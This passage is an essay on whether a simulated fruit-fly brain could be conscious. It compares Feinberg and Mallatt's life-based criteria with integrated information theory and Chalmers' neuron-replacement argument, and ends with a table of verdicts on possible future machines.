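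The company Eon Systems has since connected a simulation of this kind to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the simulation covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the body moves in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. According to Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the earlier fly model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy but had no body. In the new version, sensory signals enter the simulated brain, and its activity drives several behaviours. An earlier project, OpenWorm, worked with the far smaller nervous system of the nematode.

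"Full" is an overstatement, since 125,000 neurons is about nine tenths of the number in the finished wiring diagram of the female fly's brain. The diagram also leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in Nature in June 2026, in which many local circuits share the control of behaviour. A brain-only simulation has to replace some of those circuits with other software.

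Shiu's model also treats all neurons as electrically alike. It omits the slower signalling molecules that spread between cells, and it has no hunger or other internal state. Its connections keep the same strength however often the neurons fire, so the simulated fly cannot learn to avoid a smell as a real one can. Better data may fix some of these gaps. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents the complete wiring of a male fly's brain. It also describes a preliminary dataset that combines the structure of a single larval zebrafish's brain with recordings of activity across it.

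Braathen, in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first reasoned that a fully copied fly brain should feel pleasure and pain, then became much less confident after reading Eon's own explanation. Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria support this doubt, because a simulated fly that cannot learn from reward and punishment fails their test for feelings. They could therefore deny that the present model has feelings without mentioning life. The model does better on their test for seeing, because its wiring includes the layout of the visual maps.

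Suppose that programmers add everything the model lacks. The simulated fly now has a nerve cord, a full set of signalling molecules and connections that change with experience. It also has a simulated metabolism, so it gets hungry, and its neurons slow down if it doesn't eat. It behaves exactly like a fly and meets every criterion on the list. It lacks only life, because the computer running it draws power from a socket and does nothing to keep itself going.

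Metabolism affects how a real fly's neurons fire, and the simulation now includes those effects. If metabolism matters to experience only through its effects on firing, the simulated fly should be conscious. If it also matters in some other way, the simulated fly feels nothing. Observing the simulated fly's behaviour could not show which is true.

Chalmers has an argument against the view that experience needs living cells. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person would keep saying that nothing had changed, because the signals that control speech would be the same. If experience needed living cells, it would have to fade or vanish while the person sincerely denied it. Feinberg could reply, correctly, that the denial proves nothing, since the same signals would produce the same words either way. But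 then people could be completely wrong about their own experience, and the whole subject depends on their reports of it for evidence.

Tononi and Koch, who defend integrated information theory, disagree with Chalmers about simulations. They wrote in 2014 that a simulated brain is not conscious, just as a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space around the computer. Their argument depends on whether experience is more like bending space or more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

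Feinberg and Mallatt's discussion of living processes suggests that a computer could only simulate consciousness, just as it can simulate gravity without bending space. But their account of what consciousness does suggests that a computer could have it. In 2020 they wrote that consciousness organises sensory information into a "detailed, unified simulation of the world", ranks stimuli by importance and helps the animal choose what to do. A computer can actually do all of these things, just as it can actually add. If consciousness is more than these functions, Feinberg and Mallatt need to say what else a living brain is doing.

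### Integrated information theory on computers

Feinberg contrasts his view with integrated information theory, which gives every physical system a score called phi (Φ). Roughly, Φ measures how far the parts of a system determine its state by acting on one another, beyond what they could do separately. He argues that neither life nor complexity is enough for sentience. He says that single cells are alive but not sentient, and that computers running advanced artificial intelligence have "astronomically high phi values" but are not sentient either.

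The theory's proponents expect the reverse of Feinberg's statement, and he seems to treat Φ as a general measure of complexity. Tononi and Koch "suspect" that a computer would break up into many tiny units, each with a low Φ, because each transistor connects directly to only a few others. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says this would be true whatever program the computer ran, even a perfect simulation of a human brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the theory the same way. Nobody has calculated Φ for a whole computer, because the calculation is practical only for very small systems, so the low score is a prediction.

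*From cacophony to hierarchy* reports a Φ of 0.48 for a network whose signals run mostly forwards and 11,452 for a varied lattice with many loops. Networks that do the same job can also differ in Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) shows three such networks with different internal structures, one of which splits into two separate systems with very little Φ each.

Feinberg's argument would fail even if computers did score highly on integrated information. A high-scoring but unconscious computer would count against integrated information theory, but it would not show that consciousness requires life, because today's computers also lack several of the special features.

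Mallatt describes the theory more accurately but leaves out an important condition. He says it allows artificial consciousness as long as the network is not strictly feedforward, and that computer networks with loops already meet this requirement. But the theory requires the loops to exist in the hardware, so an ordinary chip does not meet this condition just by calculating the behaviour of a looping network.

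The material itself makes no difference. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends the theory, accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious "in the same sense as we are" if its parts acted on one another much as those of a natural brain do. An engineer could in principle build a chip with a separate physical circuit for each of the fly's neurons, connected as the neurons are. This chip and the simulation could control identical flies, but only the chip could be conscious.

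The table applies the three views to possible future machines.

| Machine | Feinberg | Mallatt | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fly simulation on an ordinary computer | Probably not conscious, because it is not alive | Not conscious, because it cannot sustain or reproduce itself | Not conscious as a whole, because the hardware splits into tiny units |
| Chip with the fly's wiring built into its circuits | Probably not conscious, for the same reason | Not conscious, for the same reason | Conscious, if its parts interact as the fly's do |
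| Robot with every special feature that feeds, repairs and copies itself | Depends on whether it counts as alive | Could be conscious | Depends on how its hardware is connected |

Feinberg and the proponents of integrated information theory agree that a simulated fly would probably feel nothing, but they disagree about what it lacks. The theory's proponents name a physical property and give a formula for it, so an engineer would know what to build. Feinberg has not identified, even in his examples from biology, a property of living cells that a chip could never have.
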